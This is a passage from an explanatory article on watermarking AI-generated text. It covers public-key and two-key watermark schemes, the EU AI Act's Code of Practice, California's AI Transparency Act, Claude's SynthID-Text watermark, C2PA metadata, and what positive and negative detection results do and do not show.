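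Milis and colleagues therefore propose using two keys and publishing one. The software picks one of them at random for each token the model writes. Anyone can run a detector with the public key, while the provider tests for both. An attacker who uses the public detector can steer only the public half of the signal. In untouched text, the two halves should be about equally strong, so a large imbalance suggests tampering. In their tests, almost all texts from the strongest forgery attack passed the watermark detector, but checking for an imbalance caught most of them.

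This scheme lets the patient check the summary at home. The public detector made the watermark easier to remove only when the attacker could change few words, because rephrasing was already so effective at removing it. The scheme helps the court much less, because someone with only the public key can't tell a genuine mark from a forged one, and only the provider, who may be the defendant, can run the test for tampering.

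## What can a watermark guarantee about origin, and what do laws ask of it?

Fairoze has published little about policy under his own name. He was a fellow at the AI Policy Hub, which the University of California's CITRIS institute and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity launched in 2022. CITRIS expected fellows to do policy research and inform policymakers with it. At the Hub's symposium in April 2025, he spoke about cryptographic methods for verifying the provenance of AI systems, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance*. He doesn't appear to have turned the talk into a policy paper. The closest he has come is a short part of *SoK*, which presents views he shares with 13 co-authors.

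They observe that governments have become keen on watermarks but have written vague laws about them. A law that calls for "detectable" content does not specify who should be able to detect it, after how much editing, or with how many false alarms. They want lawmakers to ask only for what the technology can do, and to recognise that different watermarks do different things.

They also describe watermarking as "not a silver bullet", but they think even a removable mark is useful, because most users probably won't try to remove it. The alternatives have serious problems. A provider could keep a record of everything its model writes, but this would take a lot of storage, could expose private conversations and wouldn't work for models that people run on their own computers. Software that looks for signs of AI in unmarked text typically makes at least one error per thousand texts, with no provable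 limit on false alarms. OpenAI withdrew one such detector because it was too inaccurate.

*SoK* cites Executive Order 14110, which the Biden White House issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, after the survey appeared. The order required federal agencies to report on ways of detecting, labelling and tracking AI-generated content, but it didn't require companies to watermark anything. Two laws that were still pending when the survey appeared, one in the European Union and one in California, began to apply in August 2026.

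### What the two laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

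The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns those four adjectives into practical steps. Signing it is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

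California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, doesn't require anyone to mark text. The May 2024 draft would have required a detection tool for text, but legislators later limited the duties to images, video and audio. This is easy to miss because, as LexBlog points out, the Act's definition of a generative AI system still mentions text.

An amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and kept that limit. It extended the Act from systems with more than a million monthly users to any system publicly accessible in California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The table compares the current Californian rules with the EU Code's provisions for plain text.

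| Property | EU Code, for plain text | California's Act, for images, video and audio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable detection | Providers must measure error rates and show that they are low, but the Code gives no figure | Providers must offer a tool that recognises their own system's output, with no set error rate |
| Robustness | The mark should survive word substitution, paraphrasing and translation, as far as technically feasible | The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible |
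| Unforgeability | Providers must assess attacks that copy or alter a mark to misrepresent origin, with no pass mark | The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to tamper with, with no cryptographic definition |
| Check open to the public | Providers may restrict it to verified experts for now | The tool must be free, with reasonable limits to prevent misuse |

The robustness rules require more than current watermarks can deliver. Milis and colleagues found that rephrasing by another model usually defeats a green-list watermark. A provider with a similar watermark could argue that nothing better is technically feasible, and the Code sets no numerical standard that a regulator could use to dispute this. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, subject to review by the authorities. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) had warned in *Watermarking Without Standards Is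 Not AI Governance* that watermarking could become "symbolic compliance", because companies have little incentive to build robust watermarks that outsiders can audit.

California's wording is even more demanding. Taken literally, a permanent mark is the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible under their two assumptions, so the requirement depends heavily on the words "technically feasible". To deter removal, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a separate ban on deleting digital watermarks on the day SB 1000 became law, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

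Neither law requires a text watermark to be cryptographically unforgeable. The Code comes closest by requiring files to carry digitally signed metadata. For watermarks, it requires providers to measure how well their system detects tampering with a mark.

### Who gets to run the check

The Code generally requires providers to give the public access to a detector for any content the public may see. A provider can do this by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. Plain text is an exception because its watermarks are less reliable and an inexperienced user might misread a weak result. Until better methods become standard, providers can restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.

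This gives the patient with the AI-written medical summary some protection, but not the private check that Fairoze and his co-authors had in mind. A provider that receives a text to check must delete it immediately afterwards and may not use it for unrelated purposes. The Code also encourages providers to accept a processed version that doesn't reveal the text's content. The patient may still have to persuade an expert to run the check, and both must trust the provider to follow the rules.

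The court also benefits, because anyone who runs a check can ask for a digitally signed record of the result, with a hash of the text and the time. A company couldn't easily deny its answer later, but the signature wouldn't show that the answer was correct.

An optional part of the Code encourages companies to develop public detectors that people can run on their own devices. The detector for Fairoze's text scheme already works this way. But signatories must watermark any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 800 characters, and his scheme needs at least 2,640 characters in its most compact tested setting. To fit a 328-bit signature into 800 characters, the software would have to store seven bits in every 16-character block. It would then generate about 128 candidates for each block it kept, but a block is only three or four tokens long, and ordinary prose often doesn't allow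 that many alternatives in so short a space. A provider could perhaps use a secret-key watermark for everyday answers and save signatures for long documents.

Each company has its own key, so a journalist with an anonymous text might have to try every company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for example by building a shared detector or adding a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the right detector.

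### What a result means for Claude

Anthropic, for example, has applied the Code by watermarking Claude's text with a secret-key version of SynthID-Text. By December 2026, the watermark covered its newest models and many older ones. Nearly all of these models carried it whether customers used them directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe.

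According to Anthropic, the method adds no tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. Fairoze's scheme, by contrast, discards most of the blocks it generates. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are advantages for a company that has to mark all its text.

A positive result means Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. It also doesn't identify the user, because the watermark contains no information about people, organisations or chats.

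A text's watermark is stronger when Claude chose more of the words. If a student asks Claude to translate an essay they wrote in Polish into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the argument is entirely the student's. If the student writes in English and asks Claude only to correct the punctuation, the student has already chosen nearly every word, and the watermark may be too weak to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that proofreading alone can trigger a positive result. This is possible, but Anthropic's explanation of the method suggests that it would usually require a long text or many changes.

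The person who posted a text may therefore have written most of it even if the result is positive. A positive result also doesn't show whether the text is true. If Claude summarizes a court judgment, its output will carry the watermark whether or not the summary is accurate.

Someone may also have forged the mark. *SoK* describes attackers who collected large amounts of marked and unmarked text, partly worked out a green-list rule without the key, and used it to write text that passed the check. Claude's watermark works differently, so this isn't evidence that anyone can forge it, but a court would want to know whether anyone can before treating a positive result as proof. A valid signature from Fairoze's scheme would rule out this kind of forgery for the opening block it covers, but not for the text after it.

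A negative result is harder to interpret because the text may come from another company's model, which would have a different key or no watermark. The text may also be too short for reliable detection, or someone may have paraphrased it. Anthropic warns that the absence of a mark doesn't mean a text is free of AI.

The reliability of a negative result depends mainly on whether anyone tried to remove the watermark. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and all 100 were originally watermarked. If students submit them unchanged and the detector misses 1.6%, as in the green-list experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, only about two of the 902 essays that test negative are AI-written. If the students first have another model rephrase all 100 and the detector misses 90.1%, as in the test by Milis and colleagues, about 90 of the 990 essays that test negative are AI-written. In that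 case, a negative result should lower a teacher's estimate of the chance that an essay is AI-written only from 10% to about 9%.

### Signed metadata for files

Files can carry a second kind of mark, a signed C2PA record of where they came from and how they have changed. The coalition behind the standard grew out of projects involving Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and the New York Times. When Claude makes an image, for instance, it attaches a record that Claude made or processed the file. Anyone can read this record with Anthropic's free Content Checker or another C2PA tool, but only approved organisations can use the company's text detector.

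The metadata has the advantages of an ordinary digital signature, but a valid signature shows only who signed the record. It doesn't prove that the picture shows a real event.

The metadata is also easy to remove. Taking a screenshot, changing the format or re-saving the file can remove it without anyone knowing it was there, so a missing record is weak evidence of a file's origin. In *Senator Becker Announces California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Takes Effect*, Senator Josh Becker's office describes the law as requiring "tamper-evident" provenance information. C2PA metadata fits that description, but it is a poor match for the Act's requirement that a mark be extraordinarily difficult to remove.

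Watermarks and metadata have opposite strengths, so the EU Code normally requires both for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. A watermark can survive a screenshot that strips the metadata. According to the news site TechInformed, C2PA can also connect the two, with software using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere. The public then depends on whoever stores that copy, as it would with the database that Fairoze and colleagues suggest for images.

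Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. People who check a copied paragraph therefore have to rely on the watermark, which is less certain evidence than metadata. Under the Code's exception, most of them can't run the check themselves.

### Whether text is worth marking

Some critics think lawmakers should exempt text from watermarking rules. Anda Bologa, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, sees good reasons to mark a cloned voice or a fabricated photograph, because these mislead people into believing that an event happened. She considers writing different because people dictate, translate, edit and rewrite with several tools, and a watermark can't distinguish a student who had an AI write an essay from one who asked it to improve the English. The watermark may show only that the writer needed help with the language.

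Lisinska and Castro (2024) object to mandates more generally, arguing in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* that compulsory labels are neither a reasonable nor an effective answer to problems such as misinformation and fraud. An earlier article in Lawfare urged lawmakers to avoid hard-to-reverse choices about safety mechanisms for language models.

Shark (2026), in *AI and the new rules of digital trust*, accepts that companies will sell tools for hiding AI use but argues that watermarks may still help people find out where something came from and what role AI played. He leaves the question of who takes responsibility for it to humans. EU law similarly separates origin from responsibility. In addition to the watermarking duty, Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds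 editorial responsibility.

Bologa's objection is strongest where a positive result could be used to punish someone. A university that treated Claude's watermark as proof of cheating would punish a student who had Claude translate their own essay. The objection matters much less to a developer filtering training data, who loses little by discarding a few human essays that Claude has polished. It also doesn't apply to a company that signs its model's reports so that readers can confirm their source. Letting readers do this was one of the original reasons for Fairoze's scheme, but neither law requires companies to offer it for text.
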